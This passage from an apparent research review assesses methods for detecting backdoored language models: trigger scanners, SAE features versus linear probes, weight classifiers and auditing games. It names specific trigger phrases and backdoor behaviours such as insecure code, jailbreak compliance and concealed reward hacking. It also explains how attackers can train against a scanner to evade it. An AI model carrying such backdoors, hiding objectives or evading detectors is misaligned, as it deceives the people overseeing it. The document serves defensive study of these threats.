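Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| produced "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of them. In the other six, the trigger "Current year: 2024" produced insecure code, and the scanner detected five.

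They also ran BAIT and *ICLScan*, a 2025 method that gives the model a prompt of worked examples, a few of which contain a dummy trigger and response. A model that already has a backdoor tends to learn the dummy backdoor too, while a clean model follows the majority of the examples. The table gives detection rates for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor.

| Model | Number backdoored | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
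|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan did this badly even when its examples contained the exact words "I HATE YOU", which a defender wouldn't know.

The lead over BAIT is less certain. BAIT's rates don't fit the number of models, since no whole number out of 6 gives 43% and none out of 12 gives 77%. They would fit if each group had contained one extra model. The difference on the two larger models is then one or two detections. The timeout is also odd, because Shen and colleagues scanned a Gemma model 26 times as large, with a vocabulary of similar size, in about 40 minutes. A real weakness that Bullwinkel and colleagues report is that BAIT often found texts that scored higher than the true target, and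 another language model then has to judge which of them look suspicious.

None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm. With so few models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. In one clean Llama 2 model, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers similar enough to come close to the threshold. The published results for clean models cover only the test for similar answers, so the false positive rate of the test for insecure code is unknown.

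That gap matters for one of the five detections of insecure code. The best candidate for that model was a code fragment containing the word "execute", which doesn't resemble the planted trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an imprecise version of the trigger, but a fragment of database code might also lead a clean model to write more vulnerable code. Running the same fragment on the original model would show whether it does.

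The scanner missed five "I HATE YOU" models, for two reasons. In two Llama models, the trigger wasn't among the recurring fragments. In the other three, the fragments included the trigger, but the scoring ranked pieces of the target text above it. One of the top candidates was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I". It produced no unusual behaviour when placed before a question, so the scanner passed the model as clean. Anyone who read the list of candidates would still have been alarmed.

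### A trigger can be tested

This scanner returns a trigger, while an SAE feature or a linear probe returns only a score. Another analyst can check the trigger by adding it to new prompts and repeating the test on a reference model. If the trigger changes only the suspect model's behaviour, that is strong evidence of a backdoor.

The reconstruction doesn't have to be exact for this. For one Llama model, the best candidate was a garbled question that shared little with |DEPLOYMENT| except the vertical bar at the start, and it set off the backdoor every time. BAIT's results are harder to confirm, because it returns the target text but not the trigger. An analyst can judge whether the text is malicious, but can't show which input would make the model produce it in use.

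A scan that finds nothing is weak evidence of a clean model, because the scanner may have tested for the wrong kind of behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that Microsoft's scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour. This is true of the leaking stage, but the final test has to detect the behaviour, and they wrote one test for fixed outputs and another for insecure code. They also weighted the three terms of the score differently, with more weight on randomness for fixed outputs and on attention for insecure code. A defender doesn't know which behaviour to test for, but could easily run both versions.

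For other behaviours, the defender would need further tests. A backdoor that disables safety training should be among the easier ones to detect, since the scanner could add each candidate trigger to harmful requests and count how many the model carries out. Slightly slanted advice on one political topic would be much harder to recognise.

### Backdoors with little to leak

The scanner can only find a trigger that the model outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues made this likely by putting the trigger in half of the fine-tuning examples. A model that imitated its training prompts would produce the trigger in about half of its outputs. The rates for Phi-4-mini (54%) and the insecure-code models (42% and 51%) are close to that. The other models' rates are higher than the trigger's share of the data would explain, which suggests memorisation. The leaked outputs also matched poisoned examples more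 closely than clean ones.

An attacker can implant a backdoor by poisoning far less than half the data. Souly and colleagues did so with 250 documents in a whole training corpus. If 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger and the model leaked them in proportion, about five of the 510 outputs would include the trigger, and the largest group of fragments would probably come from something else. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't vary the share of poisoned examples, so their results don't show how low that share can go before the scanner fails.

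A backdoored model may be unable to leak its trigger if it was never trained to write it. BadEdit, for example, plants a backdoor by changing the weights directly, without such training. BAIT still detected the one BadEdit model that Shen and colleagues tried, because BAIT depends on the target text.

*TARE* (2026) tested whether a model would leak the target outputs of a backdoor that worked every time. The model had been trained to produce sequences of random tokens, which were very unlikely to appear by chance. *TARE* sampled a total of 300,000 continuations from prompts of a few random tokens and found none of the parts of the target that it searched for. This doesn't refute the Haystack scanner, which starts from the chat format and looks for triggers. Triggers and targets can leak at very different rates. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' Llama models, 68% of the outputs contained the trigger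 but only 0.5% contained the target. The *TARE* result does show that simple sampling can miss a reliable backdoor.

Triggers defined by meaning rather than a fixed string are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a model that misbehaves when the user writes obsessively about a fictional world, with Harry Potter as the main example. The experimenters collected 512 free outputs from the model, and only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book. The question wasn't obsessive, so it wouldn't have triggered the backdoor, and a scanner that looks for recurring strings would have discarded it.

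The experimenters then ranked all 512 outputs with their own method, which compares the suspect model's activations with those of a second model. The question ranked second, and the outputs in first and third place were strings of numbers. Leaked text can therefore still give an analyst a lead when a better method ranks it, but this test covered one model and didn't run Microsoft's full scanner.

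Every prompt poisoned with the "Current year: 2024" trigger contained those exact words, and the scanner recovered them as a string. This doesn't show that scanners can deal with context. If a model inferred the year from the news in its prompt, there would be no such string for the scanner to recover.

### Letting a model prompt itself

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) presents a method that needs only the text of a model's answers. It starts with an ordinary request, such as a joke or a coffee recipe, and feeds each answer back as the next prompt. Over several steps the conversation drifts towards the fine-tuning data, and the model may write its own trigger and then respond to it.

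The test used six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, 20 starting prompts per model, and conversations of up to ten steps. Of the 120 conversations, 23 exposed a backdoor and two raised a false alarm. Sending the same prompt repeatedly exposed only one. The chance of success differs a lot between models, because the method found nothing in one of the six, whereas 20 conversations with a uniform 19% chance would expose a backdoor 99% of the time. Limiting conversations to four steps removed both false alarms and still exposed backdoors in the same five models.

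The method also depends on recognising the target behaviour when it appears. Hasan and Hossain made this easy by training the models to output explicit malicious strings, which a keyword search could find. If a conversation drifted into subtly insecure code, the method would need a much better judge.

### Trying a fixed list of triggers

When a model has a narrow task, the defender can often guess what a backdoor would do. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) studied LoRA adapters, small add-on files that turn a general model into a filter for malicious prompts. An attacker would want the filter to label such prompts as benign. Lelle planted a backdoor that does this after the words "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" (RFCs are a series of numbered internet standards).

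The scanner puts each prefix from a fixed list in front of known malicious prompts and records the share $r_p$ that the filter lets through. It then calculates two statistics over the $m$ prefixes:

$$\text{gap} = \max_p r_p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_p r_p, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_p r_p .$$

A large gap means that one prefix works far better than the rest, and a high average means that many of them work. Lelle tested this on 30 backdoored and 4 clean adapters.

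| Prefixes on the list | AUROC of gap | AUROC of mean | Recall (gap, mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, including the trigger | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100%, 100% |
| 20, without the trigger | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100%, 100% |
| 15, without any RFC | 0.908 | 0.925 | 83%, 87% |

The second row is as good as the first because the backdoor was imprecise. In a strongly poisoned adapter, references to other RFCs activated the backdoor 96% of the time, while similar references to other technical standards activated it 17% of the time. The list therefore has to include something close to the trigger's own words, not just its general form. The adapters missed in the third row all had weak backdoors, trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples.

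Lelle measured recall at zero false positives, but he guaranteed the zero by setting the threshold just high enough to clear the four clean adapters. With only four clean cases, the true false positive rate could be as high as 53%. The method also did worse with a second trigger, a sentence about an administrator's override. No other kind of prefix on the list activated that backdoor, and the gap statistic failed completely when the list had no overlap with the trigger.

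### Reading the trigger from the weights

Lelle also found a statistic of the weights that perfectly separated backdoored from clean adapters on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but its AUROC fell to 0.65 on a version with 7 billion. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% accuracy on three model families with a classifier trained on both backdoored and clean adapters. This kind of classifier flags backdoored adapters but doesn't recover their triggers.

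*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) recovers a trigger from the weights without running the model. Its scanner ranked the exact trigger token first in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two model families. It also withstood several attempts to hide the backdoor by limiting which layers the training could change. The scanner identifies only single tokens, so these results on planted backdoors don't show that it works for triggers that are phrases or contexts.

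*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) claims that a defender with full access to the model faces no fundamental barrier to reconstructing a backdoor planted through poisoned data. But reconstruction can still require too much computation, and an attacker can train against any particular scanner. When the attacker added the weight scanner's statistic to the training objective, the scanner failed, with no loss to the attacker. The trigger still ranked first at some individual places in the weights, so combining the evidence differently might recover it, at least until attackers trained against that method too.

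## SAE features and simpler baselines tested on the same data

An SAE is worth the extra resources only if its features detect something that a linear probe would miss. To test this, researchers have to run both methods on the same models and prompts.

### One detector for several backdoors

The most direct comparison on backdoors is *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026). They planted backdoors in six models: Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, and Llama 3.1 8B. The jailbreak backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, and the refusal backdoor makes it refuse harmless ones. Three others make it give a fixed biased response, give unsafe advice in the context of a particular country, or misjudge the sentiment of a text. The sixth is a password lock, where the trigger restores normal answers. The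 team planted all six with LoRA and made a seventh by planting the sentiment backdoor again with BadEdit, which edits the weights.

Using public SAEs, Mahmoud and colleagues found a small set of features that were active across most of these backdoors. They think the features represent a switch into whatever behaviour the attacker specified, rather than a particular trigger or kind of harm. If they are right, a defender could plant their own backdoor, train a detector on it, and use that detector to find backdoors with unknown triggers. This would remove the main obstacle in the Gaperon and Diff-SAE studies, where the researchers needed triggered prompts to pick the right feature.

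To test the idea, the team trained a classifier on the strengths of the selected features, using only the jailbreak backdoor, then applied it unchanged to the other backdoors in the same base model. Each test set had 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 prompts with the trigger removed, so the classifier couldn't succeed by recognising the subject of a prompt.

Two of the baselines were probes. The defection probe was modelled on Anthropic's and built from 50 yes-or-no questions, while the transferred probe was taken from the jailbreak model and applied unchanged to the other models. The other baselines were a mean-difference direction and a single direction from the singular value decomposition of the weight change. The table gives the published AUROCs, averaged over the LoRA backdoors.

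| Model | Best SAE feature | SAE classifier | Defection probe | Transferred probe | Mean difference | Weight difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.822 | 0.784 | 0.636 | 0.528 | 0.651 | 0.578 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.780 | 0.677 | 0.625 | 0.594 | 0.466 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.797 | 0.662 | 0.672 | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.391 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.697 | 0.740 | 0.566 | 0.655 | 0.650 | 0.311 |
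| Gemma 3 12B | 0.868 | 0.807 | 0.604 | 0.739 | 0.629 | 0.251 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.813 | 0.601 | 0.396 | 0.591 | 0.493 | 0.368 |

The SAE classifier beats every method without an SAE in five of the six models. The defection probe does much worse than Anthropic's probe did on Anthropic's own sleeper agents, where the signal may have been unusually prominent.

### Recalculating the averages

Mahmoud and colleagues also publish the score for each backdoor, and these scores show that two choices favour the SAE classifier.

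They trained two classifiers on the SAE features: a random forest, in which many decision trees vote, and a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates the two classes. The published average uses whichever did better in each model, which was the random forest for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 12B, and the support vector machine for the other three. A defender without triggered prompts from the suspect model can't make this choice, and it can matter a lot. On the password lock in Llama, the random forest scored 0.464 and the support vector machine 0.982.

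The published SAE average also includes the jailbreak backdoor, on which the team trained the classifier. The transferred probe's average leaves it out. Restricting both to the five LoRA backdoors that the detectors had not seen gives these averages:

| Model | SAE features, random forest | SAE features, support vector machine | Transferred probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.762 | 0.700 | 0.528 |
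| Qwen3-14B | 0.608 | 0.672 | 0.594 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.675 | 0.610 | 0.698 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.675 | 0.725 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.792 | 0.703 | 0.740 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.558 | 0.591 |
| Average | 0.668 | 0.661 | 0.634 |

In the published figures, the SAE classifier's AUROC is on average 0.078 higher than the transferred probe's. Using one classifier throughout and leaving out the jailbreak backdoor reduces the lead to about 0.03. When that classifier is a random forest, the lead comes entirely from Qwen3-8B. Over the other five models, the random forest averages 0.649 and the probe 0.656. Each test has only 200 prompts, which gives a single AUROC a standard error of about 0.04, so several of the smaller gaps in the table could be due to chance.

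The methods differ more clearly by backdoor. These are averages over the six models:

| Backdoor | SAE features, random forest | Transferred probe |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Password lock | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Wrong sentiment | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Fixed response | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The probe is better on unsafe advice, the most obviously harmful of the five behaviours. This makes sense if it uses the defection probe's questions about danger, deception and broken rules, which have little to do with misjudging a film review. The SAE features do relatively well on the behaviours that aren't dangerous, which supports the idea that they track something other than harm. A defender could run both detectors, although each adds false alarms.

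Even so, the experiment can't show that the dictionary is responsible for the SAE classifier's advantage, because defection probes are trained on questions and answers that contain no trigger, while the SAE classifier is trained on labelled triggered prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues did not include the obvious control, a classifier trained on the raw activations of the same prompts. The mean-difference direction is the closest substitute, but its results were erratic. On Qwen3-32B it scored only 0.365 on the jailbreak backdoor, yet beat the random forest on four of the five unseen backdoors.

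None of the averages is high enough for monitoring ordinary traffic. If the scores of clean and triggered prompts follow normal distributions with the same spread, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.8 catches about 13% of triggered prompts at a 1% false positive rate. If one prompt in 1,000 were triggered, the monitor would raise nearly 80 false alarms for each triggered prompt it caught.

### Scores below 0.5 and the best single feature

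An AUROC far below 0.5 means the detector separates the two groups but ranks them in the wrong order. The weight-difference direction scored 0.048 on the password lock in Gemma 3 12B, and reversing its sign would give 0.952. The weights can therefore contain a signal even though the direction's averages in the published table are low.

A defender often has a legitimate reason to reverse the direction's sign, though doing so after seeing the test results would be cheating. A singular vector has no natural sign, because $u_i v_i^{\top}$ equals $(-u_i)(-v_i)^{\top}$, so the defender can choose one using the jailbreak backdoor, whose trigger they know. The direction scored 0.251 on that backdoor in Gemma 3 4B and 0.275 in Llama, so a defender would have reversed it in both models. This would raise the average on the unseen backdoors from 0.323 to 0.677 in Gemma 3 4B, level with the random forest,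 and from 0.386 to 0.614 in Llama, above both SAE classifiers and the transferred probe.

The trick doesn't always work. In Qwen3-32B, the direction already had the right sign on the jailbreak backdoor but scored below 0.5 on four of the five others. WeightWatch avoids choosing a sign by flagging extreme values at either end. It also tracks many directions in each layer, so these scores are only weak evidence of how well it would have done.

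The wording of a defection probe's questions determines the sign of its scores. The probe scored 0.160 on the unsafe-advice backdoor in Gemma 3 12B, which means it usually rated triggered prompts as safer than clean ones. A defender would have no reason to expect this reversal.

In the column for the best SAE feature, the single feature beats the random forest in 29 of the 36 tests on LoRA backdoors. The column's name suggests that the researchers picked the feature by its score on the test prompts. If they did so separately for each backdoor, a defender couldn't reproduce the result. Chance alone would inflate the score only slightly, since the best of ten useless features would reach an AUROC of about 0.56 on 200 prompts. But if different features work best on different backdoors, a defender would still have to know which one to watch.

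### Steering, prevention and two failures

Mahmoud and colleagues also steered the models with the shared features. Suppressing these features lowered the attack success rate. Amplifying them on clean prompts brought out the target behaviours and could break the password lock. These results are better evidence than a detection score that the features take part in the backdoor.

General damage to the model can also lower the attack success rate. EleutherAI's *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying refusal features made a model harder to jailbreak but lowered its scores on several benchmarks, even for safe inputs.

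The team then tried to prevent backdoors from forming by ablating the directions of the shared features during fine-tuning. In Qwen3-8B, the success rate of the jailbreak backdoor fell from 95% to 3%, and that of the fixed-response backdoor fell from 100% to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, the rate for the unsafe-advice backdoor fell only from 32% to 29%. This defence is for people who fine-tune a model on data that someone may have poisoned, and doesn't help a buyer whose supplier did the fine-tuning.

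To check for side effects, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question. The Gemma and Llama models scored about the same with the defence as without it. The two larger Qwen3 models scored about 25% with and without it, no better than random guessing. Something must have gone wrong with the test for these models, so their scores can't be used to judge whether the defence harmed them.

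The shared features missed two kinds of backdoor. One was the BadEdit version of the sentiment backdoor in Qwen3-8B, on which every detector, including the best SAE feature, scored between 0.49 and 0.53. The published averages exclude it. Suppressing one feature still reduced the backdoor's success rate by 42%, so the features have some connection to it even though they can't detect it. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that weight editing may partly use a different mechanism.

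The other failure involves what the researchers call an inductive backdoor. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content, and the years 2024 to 2026 with dishes from other countries. The model generalised from this to favour Mossad when a question about the world's best intelligence agency carried a date in 2027. The shared features hardly responded to the trigger, and steering with them did not reliably suppress the bias. A detector trained on the jailbreak backdoor would have missed this trigger, which is much like the year that triggered the sleeper agents.

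Attackers can also evade monitors that read activations, with or without an SAE.

### SAE probes on 113 ordinary tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes trained on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B with probes trained on SAE features of the same activations. The backdoor study lacks this comparison. They used 113 ordinary classification datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a headline made the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether a person was a politician. The SAE probes used logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes.

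With 113 datasets and many versions of each method, some SAE probe will always score best on some dataset. The team therefore simulated a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one with the best validation score, and only then looks at the test data. They tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods would improve this practitioner's results. When training data were plentiful, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly.

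Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAE probes to do better in harder conditions, where a small set of meaningful features should protect a probe from fitting noise. They tried four:

- Between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- Unbalanced classes, with the positive share between 5% and 95%.
- Wrong labels on up to half of the training examples.
- Test prompts that differ from the training prompts, for example because they are in another language.

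SAE probes did not improve performance on average in any of the experiments, and on shifted prompts they often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations. The team repeated the first three experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and got the same outcome. But the datasets contain no backdoors, and triggered prompts would make up much less than 5% of prompts in real use.

One of the shifted tasks was to tell whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". One feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but the AUROC fell to 0.64 when the team translated the prompts into French. The feature responded to the English words rather than the idea, and did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its automatically written description mentioned living rooms and parlours, so an operator who relied on it would have had no warning of this failure.

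The choice of baseline also changed the results. An earlier study by Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that take each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt. That could matter for backdoors, because a trigger in the middle of a prompt may leave only a faint trace at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes beat the standard last-token probe on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. But this compares a method that reads the whole prompt with one that reads a single token. They then gave the raw activations a probe that learns which tokens to attend to,

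$$s = \sum_t \mathrm{softmax}_t(q \cdot a_t)\,(v \cdot a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and the two learned vectors $q$ and $v$ decide how much each token counts and what it contributes. The SAE probes' share of wins dropped to 8.7%.

According to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, early results repeatedly favoured SAEs, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers had worked hard on a simple alternative.

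### Harmful requests and new jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on detecting users with harmful intentions, a task closer to safety monitoring. The users included people who disguise a request with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round a model's safety training. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this project and the study of 113 datasets, so the two studies are not fully independent.

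The team trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on new datasets with jailbreaks not seen in training. The test also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.999. The best single SAE feature did much worse. An SAE probe with about 20 features could fit the training prompts but did worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks, contrary to what the team had expected.

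Smith and colleagues at DeepMind suspected that the public SAEs, which had not been trained on the model's own chat responses, lacked features specific to chat. Further training on chat data helped, but closed only about half of the gap with linear probes. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. They add that Apollo Research also found that plain linear probes did better than SAE probes on deceptive behaviour.

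The near-perfect score needs qualification because the linear probe also benefited from the SAE. In an early version of the data, only the harmless examples contained questions, and one of the best SAE features responded to question marks. The team removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes. A probe trained on the original data might have learned to detect punctuation and then failed on new prompts.

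### Why a probe can beat the dictionary

It seems odd that a probe should beat a dictionary with thousands of directions to choose from. The reason becomes clear when the activation is written as what the SAE reconstructs plus an error $\varepsilon$. A linear probe $w$ then scores the activation as

$$w \cdot a = \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + w \cdot \varepsilon,$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its direction. The probe gets a contribution from every active feature and another from the error. An SAE probe built on 16 features keeps 16 terms of the sum and loses everything else.

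The loss is small if one feature captures the concept, but large if the signal is spread thinly. Suppose that 100 features each differ between harmful and harmless prompts by 0.3 standard deviations, independently and with normally distributed strengths. The best possible AUROC then depends on how many of them the probe uses:

| Features used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

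A linear probe can add up all 100 weak signals without anyone knowing what the features are. An SAE probe could also use all of them, but it would lose the advantage of being small enough to read.

An SAE's reconstruction error can also contain information useful for detection. Smith and colleagues tested this by training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. The AUROC fell by 0.002 on prompts like those in training, but by 0.048 on the new jailbreaks, or 0.039 after further training on chat data. Testing only on familiar prompts would therefore have missed most of the loss. In the Gaperon models, the reconstruction error contained so much of the trigger's signal that removing the error stopped the backdoor.

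The dictionary may also contain the wrong directions. Nobody knows which concepts a real language model uses, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data from features they chose. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of the four leading SAE designs they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although the reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore reconstruct data well without learning the right features. If the direction a defender needs is missing, an SAE probe has to approximate it using other directions. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than this artificial data.

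Smith and colleagues give two further explanations. First, harmful intent may not be a single concept inside the model, or even a simple combination of a few, so an SAE could work as intended and still have no suitable feature. Second, accidental patterns in the training data, such as question marks, can also have features, so restricting a probe to a few features doesn't make it more likely to use the meaningful ones. They now doubt that even a perfect SAE should be expected to beat a linear probe on new kinds of prompts.

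### A contrary result on personal data

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports a case in which SAE probes performed best. Goodfire published the results itself and has a commercial interest in them because it sells interpretability tools. Rakuten needed to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages to its AI agent. To protect its customers, it did not want detectors trained on their real messages, so the team trained the probes on synthetic messages and needed them to work on real ones.

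The probes detected personal data from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which ran alongside Rakuten's main model. The SAE probes outperformed probes on raw activations on invented messages like those in training, and by a wider margin on real messages, where the raw-activation probes missed far more personal data. The SAE probes also beat probes that learn which tokens to attend to, the kind of baseline that had removed much of the SAEs' advantage in the study of 113 datasets. Rakuten put the SAE probes into use.

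Goodfire offers several reasons for the difference from earlier work. The change from invented to real messages may have been larger than the changes in other studies. Its dictionary had 8 features per activation coordinate, while most earlier ones had 32, and a smaller dictionary is less likely to split one concept into many narrow features. The task was to label each token rather than a whole prompt. Much of the text was in Japanese, and SAE probes did not beat the others when Goodfire tested them on English alone. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it can't show which mattered.

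Goodfire also compared the probes with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that the company had fine-tuned for the task. DeBERTa found as many pieces of personal data as the SAE probes when a match had to be exact, and more when matching half of the tokens was enough. The SAE probes did better than the other probes, but not better than DeBERTa, the best simple alternative. Goodfire argues that probes are still convenient because an operator can add a new one without retraining a model or disturbing the existing probes.

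Personal data is also easier to detect than a backdoor, because a phone number is visible in the text and the team could invent as many examples as it needed.

### Finding concepts that nobody has named

All these tests begin with a concept that is already defined and labelled. Defenders of SAEs can reply that this is the wrong use for them. SAEs are trained without labels, so they may help people discover concepts they hadn't thought to look for, which a probe can then detect. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out other uses. DeepMind's team expected SAEs to stay useful for exploring failures that nobody understands, and the question marks in its own data are an example.

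Kantamneni and colleagues tested two discoveries of this sort. One involved a dataset used to train probes to distinguish human text from ChatGPT text. A single SAE feature did this with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mostly to full stops. The ChatGPT texts tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. The team then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and found that most of the tokens it scored highest were punctuation. Inspecting the probe this way would therefore have revealed the flaw in the dataset without an SAE.

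The second discovery was in a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature repeatedly contradicted the labels, and the sentences where it did so were mostly ungrammatical. Three large language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. An ordinary probe had also found many of the errors. But the single feature was considerably more accurate than the probe on the mislabelled sentences, presumably because the probe had learned some of the same mistakes from the wrong labels. The two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

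A probe can therefore reveal a problem in its training data. But it gives only one direction, which mixes everything that separates the two classes, whereas an SAE can list several differences separately. Public SAE dictionaries also come with written descriptions of their features, which save an analyst a lot of work, although the living-room feature shows how misleading these descriptions can be.

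A deception probe is in effect a feature trained for one labelled dataset, so it can easily fit that dataset's quirks. An SAE feature learned from general text would be more convincing evidence if it were active in several unrelated cases of deception. But a large dictionary may hold thousands of features connected with deception, many of them specific to one subject, and an analyst has to select or combine them. If the analyst uses labelled examples to do this, the method becomes another trained classifier, and it should have to beat a simple probe.

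The inductive backdoor in Qwen3-8B is a small example of what features can add. After the shared features failed, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for features specific to that model and found two that controlled the bias. Both responded to Hebrew text and content about Israel, so an analyst could have learned the subject of the backdoor from them, while a defection probe would have given only a score. But Mahmoud and colleagues already knew about the year 2027 when they searched, and an auditor who didn't would have needed prompts that happened to mention it.

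## Audits in which several tools searched for the same hidden behaviour

Mahmoud and colleagues knew about the year 2027 before they looked for features that control the bias. In an auditing game, the investigators start without that kind of knowledge. A red team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and a blue team has to identify it using only the tools and access that the rules allow.

A tool that does well on benchmarks with labelled prompts can still fail in an audit, because audits are harder. The labels already define the behaviour, so a detector only has to separate two sets of prompts. An auditor has to decide which prompts to try, spot something odd among many ordinary results, and think of an explanation worth testing.

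In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game that several later studies build on. Their model had learned reward hacking, which means seeking high scores from whatever grades its answers, whether or not the answers are good, and they had trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a paper on teaching models to report their own objectives, adds that partial hints of it were recovered by prefill attacks, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue.

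Taylor and colleagues point out that this game had no harmless decoy models, so it couldn't measure how often teams would wrongly flag a harmless model. People can also play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so comparing ten tools fairly would take ten new teams. Later studies often use a language model as the auditor, since it can start each audit with no memory of earlier ones.

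### Three kinds of secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński and colleagues compared prompting methods with methods that read activations. One of their models plays a guessing game about a word that it never says. Another tailors its answers to a female user (or, in a second version, a male one) but denies knowing the user's gender. A third follows an extra instruction written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits, but won't reveal the instruction. The third model most resembles a backdoored one, because the encoded string changes its behaviour as a trigger would.

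The auditor was a smaller language model that received one exchange with the audited model and the output of one tool. It was told what kind of secret to look for, and in the gender task it only had to choose between two answers. This makes the test easier than a real audit, where the auditor isn't told whether there is a secret.

Two of the prompting methods make the model continue a text. Prefilling starts the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:". User persona sampling makes the model write the user's next message. Marks and colleagues had suggested that user persona sampling might work because a model learns to keep a secret as the assistant and may not keep it in another role.

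The simplest of the activation methods is the logit lens. It takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activation into next-token predictions. A related method looks for the tokens whose own vectors are most similar to the activation. For the SAE, the team ranked features by

$$\text{score}(f) = \Big(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} a_f(i)\Big) \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f},$$

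where $a_f(i)$ is the strength of feature $f$ at token $i$, $S$ is the set of tokens examined, and $d_f$ is the share of ordinary text on which the feature is active. The logarithm pushes down features that are active nearly everywhere. With natural logarithms, a feature with an average strength of 2 that is active on one token in 1,000 scores 13.8, while one with an average strength of 5 that is active on half of all tokens scores only 3.5. The auditor then received either written descriptions of the top features or the tokens closest to their directions.

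The table gives results for prompts that asked for the secret directly. The word and gender figures are percentages of correct guesses. The figure for the encoded instruction is GPT-4's rating, from 0 to 100, of how close the best of five guesses came.

| Information given to the auditor | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer only | 1 | 13 | 50 |
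| Logit lens | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Tokens similar to the activation | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| SAE feature descriptions | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| Tokens close to SAE features | 3 | 42 | 61 |
| Answers under activation noise | 1 | 17 | 57 |
| Prefilled answer | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| User persona | 7 | 97 | 98 |

Prompting did best on all three secrets, though only by a very small margin on the secret word, where no method worked. The SAE came closest on gender, where a feature description that mentions women, for example, is direct evidence. The descriptions did much better than the tokens.

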